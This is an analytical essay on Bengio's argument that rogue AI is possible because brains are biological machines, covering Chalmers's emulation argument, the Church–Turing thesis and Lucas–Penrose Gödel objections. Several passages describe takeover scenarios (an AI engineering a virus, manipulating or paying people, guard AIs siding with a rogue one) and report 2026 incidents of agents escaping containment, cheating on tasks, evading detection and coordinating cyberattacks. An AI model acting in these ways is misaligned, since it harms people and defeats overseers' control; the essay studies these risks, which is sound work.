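# The brain as a biological machine and the earlier arrival dates for human-level AI given by Bengio and Hinton

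## Bengio's argument and the place of the brain in it

On 22 May 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a professor of computer science at the University of Montreal, published a blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He argued that people could one day build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on its own and does catastrophic harm. He set out the argument in numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims. He began by stating that human brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence.

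Bengio had helped create the technology he was now warning about. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019), which gives the award, credited the three with the breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". Hinton was then an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and also worked at Google, and LeCun was a professor at New York University. Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

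A neural network is a computer program loosely modeled on the brain. It contains many simple units, and each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one affects the other. A training procedure sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. A deep network has many layers of units. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large deep network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by making these predictions one after another. Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's who later co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had a crude forerunner of the LLM working by 2010. According to the University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*, he would give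 it some opening text and have it continue in the style of Wikipedia.

The LLMs of 2023 could do only some of what people do. Bengio describes the gap with a distinction from psychology between *system 1*, which is fast, intuitive thinking, and *system 2*, which is slow, deliberate reasoning. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published a month after the post, he wrote that AI had improved rapidly at language and intuitive understanding. He listed system 2 abilities that still needed work, including reasoning, modeling the world, understanding cause and effect, and estimating uncertainty. The three laureates disagreed about how much was missing. In the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee that July, Bengio reported that Hinton thought people probably already knew the necessary ingredients. LeCun and Bengio himself thought that researchers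 had mostly worked out intuition but still lacked parts of reasoning. The disagreement matters because the last step of Bengio's argument applies only once people know the principles.

### From the brain to a rogue AI

Bengio first defines a *potentially rogue AI*, or rogue AI for short, as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". A system can meet this definition without ever hurting anybody, because the definition concerns what the system could do. He defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals and tries to achieve them. Those goals may be subgoals that it forms while pursuing a goal that a person gave it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, which summarizes the post for general readers, contrasts such systems with toasters and calculators, which people use for their own goals.

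The argument itself has five steps.

| Step | Content | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 (the feasibility premise) | "Human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines." | A scientific consensus about brains |
| Hypothesis 2 (the digital-advantage premise) | A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass human intelligence, because computing technology brings further advantages | Facts about computers, such as the ease of copying and pooling what they learn |
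| Claim 1 | People could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed | Hypotheses 1 and 2, and existing ways of training AI to pursue goals |
| Claim 2 | Such an AI would be potentially rogue if its goals did not strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere | The two definitions |
| Claim 3 | People could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles needed for superintelligence | Claims 1 and 2, and the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals |

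The digital-advantage premise is that if a computer had human-level learning abilities, it would go on to surpass the human level. The feasibility premise is Bengio's reason for thinking that such a computer can exist. From the two together he concludes that superintelligence, by which he means an AI smarter than people across the board, is possible. To reach Claim 1, he adds that such an AI could be given goals. Engineers already give systems goals through reinforcement learning, in which they reward some outcomes and not others to train a system that pursues the rewarded outcomes with some degree of skill. He also expects that people will be able to state goals in ordinary language, as they do when instructing an LLM, so almost anyone could give a powerful system a vicious goal.

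Claim 2 does not depend on the brain and follows almost directly from the definitions, since a system that is smarter than everyone, and whose goals do not guarantee respect for human needs, could behave catastrophically. In Bengio's example, an AI asked to fix climate change designs a virus that kills much of the human population, because people are the main obstacle to the goal and the instructions were not clear enough about what counted as harm. Bengio grants that researchers might learn to build well-aligned systems, whose goals match human intentions and values, but says that they do not yet know how and that a large difference in power could amplify even a slight mismatch.

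Claim 3 combines the two earlier claims and is more modest than the post's title might suggest. Bengio asserts that people *could* build a rogue AI once they know how to build superintelligence, but not that anyone will, and he gives no date. He raises this distinction himself as a counter-argument and concedes it before describing how a rogue AI might come about. The quickest route is that someone with the skill and means who wants to destroy humanity deliberately builds one. Carelessness could also lead to one, as when an army or a company gives its systems more autonomy to gain an edge and the systems form harmful subgoals. He also describes a slower process, in which competition among developers keeps selecting the more autonomous designs.

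Bengio overstates his premises in two places. When he introduces the reasons for the digital-advantage premise, he restates the feasibility premise as "we understand principles that can give rise to human-level learning abilities". The feasibility premise is only that human-level intelligence is possible, not that anyone understands how to produce it, and by his own account in the same months the principles of reasoning were still missing. Later he writes that knowing the recipe for a rogue AI is "only a matter of time, according to Claim 3", but Claim 3 does not include this. These overstatements do not invalidate the argument, because Claim 3 is still conditional on knowing the principles, but readers could easily take from them a forecast that the five steps cannot support. Bengio and Hinton did move their forecasts of human-level AI to within a couple of decades that year, but based on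 the progress of LLMs rather than on this argument.

In his testimony, Bengio defines human-level AI as AI "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks", which sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. In the FAQ, he calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. Both definitions are easier to meet than the across-the-board superiority he has in mind in the post, because neither requires a system to outperform people on every task.

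### What the brain is evidence for

Bengio spends only a few sentences on the feasibility premise. He writes that the scientific community generally accepts it because of a consensus among biologists that human brains are complex machines. He offers no survey of biologists, and the eight works in his notes are about machine learning, AI safety and global policy. He can still safely assert the consensus if "machine" means a physical system that works by ordinary cause and effect. On that reading the brain is an *existence proof*, a working example which shows that matter can be arranged to produce human-level intelligence but doesn't show how to do it.

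It does not follow that the arrangement can be a computer. A stomach is also a machine in the biologist's sense, but a perfect computer simulation of one would not digest food. To extend the argument from brains to computers, Bengio relies on *computational functionalism*, the view that intelligence, and even consciousness, consists of computations and causal relations that at some level do not depend on the material running them. He argues that anyone who rejects the feasibility premise must either reject this view or believe in a supernatural ingredient. A chess program plays the same game on a phone as on a server with different chips. Computational functionalists think the same is true of minds, and that neurons are one kind of hardware among others.

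Bengio calls this view the basic hypothesis behind computer science and its idea of the universal Turing machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing originated the idea and explained it for general readers in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He describes a wheel that clicks to the next of three positions every second. A lever can stop it, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. One table gives the next position for every combination of present position and lever setting, and another gives the state of the lamp. Together they describe the device completely, so a person or a digital computer can use them to work out what the wheel will do. A digital computer with enough memory and speed can do the same for any device that jumps between a finite number of distinct states. A universal machine can imitate all such devices in this way, given a description of each. The universal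 Turing machine is the idealized form, with unlimited memory.

Bengio's phrasing does not distinguish universality, a mathematical result about computing machines, from computational functionalism, a philosophical thesis about minds. A person can accept Turing's proofs about universal machines and still doubt that such machines can run a mind. Turing himself wrote that the nervous system, unlike the wheel, is certainly not a machine of distinct states, since a small error about the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. But he argued that imitation need not be exact. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what figure the analyser would print for pi, but it could choose among values from 3.12 to 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find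 it very hard to tell the two apart.

Bengio gives further reasons for the premise in his other writings of 2023. In the FAQ, he repeats the point about consensus and adds that there is "no evidence of inherent impossibility" in building machines as intelligent as people, which puts the burden of proof on the doubter. In the testimony, he recalls the hypothesis behind his career, that a few scientific principles explain intelligence much as the laws of physics explain the physical world, and he considers two decades of success with deep learning compelling evidence for it. This success is the most useful of his reasons because working systems are evidence about what computers can do, while biologists would agree about brains even if every attempt at AI had failed.

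### The premise from Turing to Sutskever

The argument from the brain is as old as the field. Turing gave it in almost its present form in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He argued that a digital computer can imitate any machine of a very wide class, so if real brains are "a sort of machine", a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He said listeners could reasonably challenge the assumption that calculation can in principle predict what the brain does. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules this out. They could also challenge the assumption that the computer has enough speed and storage. Turing guessed that it would need to be at least a hundred times as large as the machine then running at Manchester.

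Even granting all that, nobody knew what program to write. Turing compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, with no paper and no idea what to write. He nevertheless expected that someone would find the program. Later in the talk he said, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do ..." Bengio took up this worry seventy-two years later.

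In 1950, Turing admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he spent most of his paper answering objections. One passage compares the mind to an onion. Whenever science explains some operation of the mind mechanically, people say that this was only a skin and that the real mind lies further in, but perhaps the last skin has nothing inside it. Turing called this a recitation "tending to produce belief", not an argument. Bengio's remark that there is no evidence of impossibility belongs to the same tradition, though by 2023 he could also point to working systems.

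The first plan for AI as a discipline rested on a related premise. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month, ten-man study in the summer of 1956. It would be based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it". Like Turing, they thought the main obstacle was a lack of programs rather than of machine capacity. Their conjecture is stronger than Bengio's premise in one respect, because it requires that people can describe intelligence. People recognize faces and judge characters without being able to say how, and if nobody can ever describe these abilities, the Dartmouth conjecture is false.

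Turing had already suggested a way round the difficulty, which was to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years and wasting nothing, might write out an adult mind by hand, and he wanted a faster method. The teacher of a child machine would often know little about what was going on inside it. Deep learning is much closer to this plan than to a precise description of each ability. The "principles" in Bengio's argument are therefore principles of how a machine can learn what humans learn, and people need to discover them but do not need to write down what the machine will know.

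Sutskever stated the premise most briefly, in a speech on 6 June 2025 at the University of Toronto, which was awarding him an honorary doctorate. In the extract that Shimabukuro (2025) published, he predicts that AI will one day do everything people can do. His reason is that "the brain is a biological computer", so a digital computer should be able to do the same things. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes the same words and observes that he was relying on intuition rather than technical detail. Turing called the brain a sort of machine, but treated the assumption that calculation could predict its behaviour as a separate point that a listener might dispute. The phrase "biological computer" includes that assumption in the description of the brain, and a biologist can agree that brains are machines without accepting it. Sutskever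 also said that AI *will* do all these things, whereas Bengio, in Claim 3, said only that it "could".

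## How much of the premise the rogue-AI case needs

Sutskever's phrase "biological computer" combines several claims, and people often read as much into Bengio's phrase "biological machines". Someone who says that AI can match the brain because the brain is a machine may mean any of four claims.

| Name | The claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Physical claim | The brain works by physical processes alone | Something nonphysical could affect what the brain does |
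| Computability claim | A computer can reproduce what those processes achieve | The brain could be physical but use processes that no computer can follow closely enough |
| Affordability claim | A computer can do so with resources people can afford | The computation could exist but take more hardware, energy or time than anyone will ever have |
| Discovery claim | People can find the design, or train a system that has it | An affordable design could exist and nobody might ever hit on it |

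Chess shows how some of the later claims could be true while others are false. The game has a finite number of positions, so a computer could in principle play perfectly by working through all of them, but no machine anyone could build would finish. There may also be a short program that plays perfectly on an ordinary laptop, in which case the only obstacle is that nobody has found it.

The consensus among biologists that Bengio cites supports only the physical claim in the table. Biologists have no special expertise in how much computing power it would take to do what the brain does, or in whether engineers will learn how to do it. According to Bengio's Claim 3, people could build a rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles of superintelligence. If they never learn those principles, Claim 3 could be true without giving anyone reason to worry. The rogue-AI case therefore also needs the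 discovery claim to be true and somebody to be able to afford to build the AI.

The discovery claim does not depend on the physical claim. If a company trains a system that can do what people do, then such a system is possible, even if people have souls. The brain is useful to the argument mainly before such a system exists, as a reason to think that the attempt to build one could succeed.

### From a physical brain to a computable one

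People often get from the physical claim to the computability claim by citing the Church–Turing thesis, which the logician Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936. Even John Searle, a philosopher famous for denying that a program could be enough for a mind, wrote in 1992 that the possibility of simulating the brain followed "trivially" from Church's thesis. But the thesis is only that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. It does not cover physical systems in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Church and Turing's arguments for it do nothing to show that a computer can simulate a brain.

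The philosopher Jack Copeland calls this mistake the Church–Turing fallacy. Piccinini's *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007) describes it as concluding that Turing machines can simulate mental capacities simply because the brain is a mechanism and the Church–Turing thesis is true. Piccinini finds what may be the earliest example in John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing.

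A different thesis, the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, would justify the step. This is the thesis that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed versions of it in 1985. Deutsch's original version required perfect simulation, but he saw that a Turing machine could not perfectly simulate classical physical systems, because their quantities vary continuously while the machine moves between distinct states. Requiring only a specified accuracy avoids this problem. If the thesis is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a brain to any chosen accuracy.

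The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is an open question whether it is true, and lists more than a dozen attempts since the 1960s to describe physical processes that would violate it. In 1981, for example, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation of physics can start from a computable state and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. Nobody knows whether nature ever produces the starting state they used.

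A weaker thesis has much better support, but it does not settle the dispute about the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes "bold" versions, which cover every physical process, from a "modest" one, which covers only processes people could use to compute. A usable process must have inputs and outputs that people can read, follow a rule they can specify independently of the process, and give the same result when repeated. There are good reasons to believe the modest version, since every computing device people have built fits it. But it applies to the brain only if the brain's work is computation in this sense, which is a large part of what a doubter disputes.

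This uncertainty probably doesn't undermine Bengio's case. The physical Church–Turing thesis covers every finite physical system, but he needs only a claim about brains. A computer also doesn't have to simulate the brain's processes to reproduce what they achieve, just as a pocket calculator does arithmetic without simulating a clerk. The thesis would be enough to establish the computability claim, which could be true even if the thesis were false. Some critics, including Roger Penrose, argue that human thinking in particular is beyond any computer, and their arguments are more directly relevant to Bengio's case than exotic waves are.

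A person can also accept the physical Church–Turing thesis in full and still doubt that anyone will ever run a useful simulation of a brain. According to the same encyclopedia entry, whether people can in practice approximate a process as closely as they want depends on how the system behaves, how much they know about it, and how much time, processing speed and memory they have.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

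The most careful version of the inference from brains to AI is older than Bengio's post. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out in order to force opponents to say which step they reject. By AI he means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behavior. The argument runs:

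1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. He writes that every organ of the body appears to be one and that the brain is no exception. His first premise is therefore the physical claim plus the claim that the processes are lawful. He takes seriously the possibility that a nonphysical mind affects the brain in ways that nobody could emulate, but sees little evidence for it.

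The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which combines the computability, affordability and discovery claims. Chalmers supports this premise in two ways. First, he argues that people can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and can therefore emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. This is the physical Church–Turing thesis again, and it shows at most that an emulation is possible in principle. Second, he argues that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. Only this second reason bears on what people *will* be able to do, and it is an extrapolation.

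Chalmers makes the extrapolation safer by defining "before long" as within centuries. When a critic suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate, Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections well, another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They are plausible enough, but an argument that relies on having three centuries gives little reason to expect human-level AI in twenty years. In 2010 Chalmers thought it more likely than not that such AI would exist by 2100, and would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

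Emulation's great advantage as a route to AI is that people would need to scan and copy a brain, but not to know why it works. In his reply, Chalmers notes that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding, which could come later from experiments on the emulation. This method makes the discovery claim easier to satisfy but the affordability claim harder, because the copy has to include every detail that might matter.

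The third premise is true almost by definition. An emulation replicates human patterns of behavior, and Chalmers stipulates that he measures intelligence wholly by behavior and dispositions to behave. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block had argued that an emulated brain might lack a mind or real understanding. Chalmers disagrees, but he doesn't have to settle the matter here because of his stipulation. Systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds or real understanding.

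Chalmers defines a *defeater* as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavorable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are cases where people do not want to build AI or actively prevent each other from building it. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, but when he discussed the subject at the US Military Academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI, since a foreign power might then build it first. His definition is narrower than "anything that prevents AI", which would have made the conclusion trivial. Chalmers admits that its boundary is unclear. If emulating a brain turns out to cost more than the world can pay, one could call the expense a defeater,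 or say that people never had the capacity and the second premise was false.

Chalmers's conclusion is also only about the human level. Once people can emulate a brain accurately, emulating it more accurately does not make it smarter. He expects emulations to speed up the search for something better, for instance by running on faster hardware, but going beyond the human level requires some other method. Bengio needs his digital-advantage premise for the same reason.

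Chalmers also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In his reply he gave this argument a secondary role, partly because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and people would find themselves on a planet where that luck had occurred even if such planets were very rare.

### The gaps in Bengio's version

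Under Hypothesis 1, Bengio writes only that *if* people could figure out the principles of their own intelligence, they should be able to build AI at the same level or better. His restatement of this feasibility premise as "we understand principles" wrongly drops the "if". Chalmers makes the corresponding claim a separate premise and defends it separately.

The summary at the top of the post makes the more careful claim that researchers have demonstrated principles behind "several aspects of human intelligence", such as learning intuitive knowledge from examples and using language skillfully. This is probably what he meant. But knowing those principles supports the conclusion that a machine could surpass people in those aspects, and the digital-advantage premise is about surpassing them in general.

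In the FAQ, Bengio gives a better way to close the gap. He writes that even if people do not fully master the principles of intelligence, computers have advantages that brains lack, such as learning from far more data than anyone could read in a lifetime. On this view, quantity can make up for some of the missing principles. LLMs are some evidence for this, but the argument depends on how far quantity can go, and the fact that the brain is a machine does not strengthen it.

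A second gap is that Bengio lists only two ways to reject Hypothesis 1, believing in a supernatural ingredient and rejecting computational functionalism. A person could accept that the brain is physical and that the right computation would be intelligent, but still think that nobody will ever find that computation.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend a position close to this one in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They describe themselves as strict materialists and deny that intelligence involves anything nonphysical. The physicalist argument is that the brain is a physical system and that a universal quantum computer can simulate any physical system. One of their three replies is that the simulation principle is a conjecture, which is correct. Another is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict what happens in an open environment. This seems beside the point,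 because people cannot predict their environment either, and an AI with human abilities would only have to cope with it as well as they do.

In their remaining and most important reply, Landgrebe and Smith claim that people cannot obtain a complex system's equations and starting conditions. They do not claim that its behavior would be uncomputable if people knew them. To simulate a brain from physics, someone would have to specify the initial quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

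This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle. It is weaker against Chalmers, who asks only for approximate patterns of behavior, and weaker still against Bengio, who expects people to train an AI rather than copy a brain. (Landgrebe and Smith have a separate argument against trained systems.) But it does show that Bengio's list of ways to reject Hypothesis 1 is incomplete. Bengio could answer that people who think human-level AI is possible but forever out of reach are not rejecting the hypothesis, which is only that such AI is possible. But then the hypothesis is too weak to support Claim 1, that people could build a superintelligent AI.

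One can also accept Hypothesis 1 on grounds that do not help Bengio's case. If Penrose is right that human thinking relies on quantum processes no algorithm can capture, engineers might still build an artificial system that uses the same processes, as Chalmers points out. He adds that nothing in his own argument requires AI to be a computer. Human-level AI would still be possible, so the feasibility premise would hold.

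The digital-advantage premise might not hold for every machine with human-level intelligence. Bengio's first reason for it is that an AI can copy itself onto any number of other computers and pool what all the copies learn. A program allows this because it is a pattern of distinct symbols, which a computer can duplicate exactly. An artificial brain whose abilities depended on the fine physical state of one device might have to learn everything for itself, as a child does. Even if a factory made millions of these brains, they could share what they knew only by something like talking. They might still surpass people by being larger or faster, but Bengio would need to argue for that separately. His case requires an intelligence that runs on a computer, but Hypothesis 1, as he words it, does not mention computers.

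### Where the case needs less than the premise

In other respects, Bengio's premise is broader than the rogue-AI case needs, since computational functionalism, as he states it, covers consciousness as well as intelligence, and the case depends only on intelligence. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post, he writes that nothing in his argument depends on AI systems having subjective experiences. He uses words like "seek" for them in the way people say that a plant seeks sunlight. Respondents to an expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), gave a median probability of 90% that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, but someone who put that probability at zero could still accept that a computer might out-plan people and harm them.

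The AI does not have to resemble a brain either. When a critic thought that building superhuman AI would require complete self-knowledge, Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a route quite different from that of human intelligence. This makes the discovery claim easier to believe, because people can look for any design that works, not just nature's. But the brain proves that at least one arrangement of matter has human-level intelligence, and the less a deep network has in common with that arrangement, the weaker the brain is as evidence that the network will reach that level. People then have to rely more on what the network can do.

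In the FAQ, Bengio uses *superdangerous* for a superhuman AI that would seriously threaten humanity if it had goals that could lead to catastrophe. The skills that would make it so include strategic reasoning, persuasion and manipulation, developing new technologies, and hacking. His largest concession is that an AI could be a threat without being completely general or surpassing people at every task. An AI that mastered language but not robotics, for instance, could form manipulative emotional bonds with people through conversation and pay or persuade them to act for it. He suggests that organized criminals would probably carry out well-paid jobs without knowing that an AI was paying.

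If this is right, many arguments against human-level AI are less reassuring than they seem. A proof that no computer will ever write a great novel or raise a child well would not show that computers can't hack systems or persuade people. The danger would remain even though the feasibility premise would be false, at least as a claim about the whole of human intelligence.

Bengio pushes the point too far, though, when he writes that even a virus, the least intelligent entity of all, could destroy humanity. A virus can be deadly without being intelligent, but it does not form plans or respond to what its victims intend, and the fear of rogue AI is largely a fear of something that would. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) goes further than Bengio and argues that the nearer threat is machines with the agency of simple organisms. A machine that drew energy from its environment and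 produced its own replacements could, like smallpox or zebra mussels, do widespread harm without being clever. That may be true, but it is a different danger from Bengio's, and it depends on self-fueling, self-reproducing machines rather than on anything in the five steps.

Lowering the bar also weakens a later step in the argument. An AI with a few dangerous skills is easier to build than one that outperforms people at everything, but it is also easier to stop, because people keep the advantage wherever the AI is weak. Bengio has to assume the same abilities when considering whether anyone can build the AI and whether it would win against people.

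### What the premise does not supply

Even a complete proof that people can build human-level AI would not show that such an AI would have harmful goals. Hossaini points out that intelligence does not in itself motivate behavior. In Bengio's argument, an AI's goals come from elsewhere, mainly from reinforcement learning and people's instructions. His September 2026 post describes two sources in more detail. An AI first learns to imitate text that people wrote while pursuing their own goals, so the patterns it reproduces carry those goals. It then learns by trial and error to do whatever scores well. Staying in operation and gaining control are steps toward almost any goal, so the AI may come to pursue them even though nobody asked it to.

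He was writing about a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents are stronger evidence about harmful goals than any reflection on biology could be. They were not a catastrophe, but they are evidence that ordinary training can produce systems that act against their developers' wishes.

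The premise also doesn't imply that people will fail to align an AI with what they want. Nurses and mass murderers both have human brains, so the existence of such brains doesn't show what values a machine that matched them would have. For this step, Bengio relies on the record of alignment research, which he finds has produced little reassurance in more than a decade. Even an AI that understood perfectly what people wanted might not do it. He compares aligning an AI to writing laws for corporations, which keep finding loopholes.

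Finally, a rogue AI would have to overcome human resistance, a step that early readers of the post objected Bengio had skipped. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might well overpower humanity as it was in 2023, when people had no comparable AI to help them. But if people can build one superhuman AI they can build others, and by the time a rogue one appears they may have many systems, as capable or nearly so, to help them find and stop it. This is a good objection because the readers accepted both hypotheses and used them to argue against the conclusion. Chalmers had made a similar point in 2010. He considered whether a single AI determined to create ever more intelligent successors would be enough to bring them about, and answered that it might be if it came first, but that otherwise other AIs might keep it under control.

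A month after the post, Bengio's FAQ partly filled the gap. He invited experts to estimate separately the probability that people could protect themselves from a rogue AI. But he asked about "existing defensive measures", and the objection concerns defenses that do not exist yet.

Bengio gives his best reply in later answers, where he agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one. He worries most about a scenario with no comparable AIs, because somebody has just found an improved algorithm that produces a major jump in intelligence with the computing power and data already available. The people in charge of the new system would then have "something like dynamite in their hands". He also points out that the defending AIs would have to be safe and aligned, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

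The second part of this reply is more secure than the first. The first depends on the jump being large and sudden, so the objection stands if progress is gradual and several developers stay close together. The second holds at any speed, and Bengio's 2026 argument that reward-seeking agents will rationally cooperate whenever their goals overlap strengthens it. If he is right, a thousand AIs that learned from similar data and rewards may not be independent guards, and some might side with the system they were supposed to stop. Even reliable guards may be too late against some attacks. An engineered virus could spread around the world while better AIs on the human side were still designing a vaccine, which people would then have to manufacture and distribute to everyone.

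## Arguments that no computer can do what a brain does

People need to worry about resisting a rogue AI only if somebody can build one. Some philosophers and scientists have argued that nobody can build one out of a computer. They dispute the computability claim, that a computer can reproduce what the brain's physical processes achieve. Some argue that people do things no computer will ever do. Others accept that a computer might do everything a person does, but deny that it would understand or feel anything. Only the first argument, if correct, would defeat Bengio's argument, because he needs a system that acts intelligently, whatever it feels.

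Most objections to conscious computers leave open whether a computer could do what a brain does. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, sorted fourteen such objections by the kind of obstacle each one raises. Three are reasons to think a computer cannot give the right outputs for its inputs, one based on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, one on chaos in the brain, and one on the sheer amount of computation. The other eleven concern how a system gets from input to output, or its physical makeup. Even if all eleven are right about consciousness, a computer might still behave just as a person does. In integrated information theory, for example, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, and some proponents deny that digital computers can be conscious. But the theory also implies that an unconscious system can perform any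 behavior that a conscious one can.

### Lucas and the Gödel sentence

Gödel's theorem, published in 1931, is about formal systems. A formal system has fixed axioms and fixed rules for deriving further statements, so a machine can check any proof in it. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which let him turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any system that includes simple arithmetic, he could construct a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "This sentence is unprovable in this system". Suppose the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial. If it proved the Gödel sentence, it would have proved something false and would contradict itself. So it cannot prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

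The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. Anyone could write these down as axioms and rules, so the arithmetical truths the machine can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
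3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something the machine cannot, and this holds for any machine anyone proposes.

An engineer could add a machine's Gödel sentence to its axioms, but the result would be a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. A machine that keeps adding such sentences automatically has the same limitation, because some finite rule must generate them, and the larger system that includes the rule has its own Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist names a machine and Lucas then finds something it can't do. Turing had remarked in 1950 that this is only a petty triumph over one machine, and that nobody triumphs over all machines at once. Lucas replies that one necessary difference, however trivial, shows that a mind and a machine are not the same thing, regardless of which is superior.

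The argument goes wrong at its third step. Gödel's theorem shows that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the system can prove this conditional too. The person has an advantage only if he or she knows that the system is consistent. Someone could reasonably claim to know this about a textbook system of arithmetic, but the system in question has to capture everything a human mathematician can prove and may be as complicated as a brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* credits this objection to Paul Benacerraf, who argued in 1967 that people might be machines too complex to work out their own Gödel sentence, let alone see that it is true.

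Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that human beings are machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its Gödel sentence, so the theorem sets no limit on it. Lucas answers that people's contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". People give up a contradiction when they notice it, and they don't go on to believe just anything. This is a fair description of how people behave, but their reasoning could still contain a hidden contradiction. Lucas himself brings up naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense and turned out to be inconsistent. He later added that people must perhaps assume their own consistency to think at all, but an assumption they can't avoid may still be false.

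C. H. Whiteley proposed a sentence that poses the same problem for Lucas as the Gödel sentence poses for a machine: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everybody else can see that it is true if Lucas is consistent, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. It would be odd to conclude from this that his critics have a kind of mind that he lacks.

### Penrose's two versions

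The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), with much more care about what mathematicians can know. Replying to nine critics, Penrose (1996) noted that none had disputed his basic conclusion, that mathematicians do not find truths by using a "knowably sound algorithm". An algorithm is sound if everything it yields is true. Chalmers, one of the nine, accepts the conclusion but does not think it counts against AI. People might run on a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound, as Gödel's theorem would lead one to expect.

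Penrose finds this far-fetched. The algorithm would have to deal correctly with mathematics well beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and natural selection would not have favored such an algorithm in ancestors who did no mathematics. He thinks that selection favored a general capacity for understanding, which is not computational. But a general capacity to learn would have helped those ancestors just as much if it were computational, so evolutionary history doesn't settle whether it is. He also argues that people could inspect the algorithm as a set of axioms and rules and would find each of them plainly valid. Chalmers answers that a simulation of a whole brain would look nothing like a tidy logical system. It would take in a statement, process it, and return a yes or a no, and any rules a logician managed to extract might be as hard to assess as the brain itself. The same is true of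 neural networks, so this version of the argument has little bearing on modern AI.

Penrose's second version is cleverer, and he complained that almost everyone had missed it. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of my mathematical reasoning. I am sound, so F is sound, and so is the larger system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just worked out that it is true using only my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever F may be.

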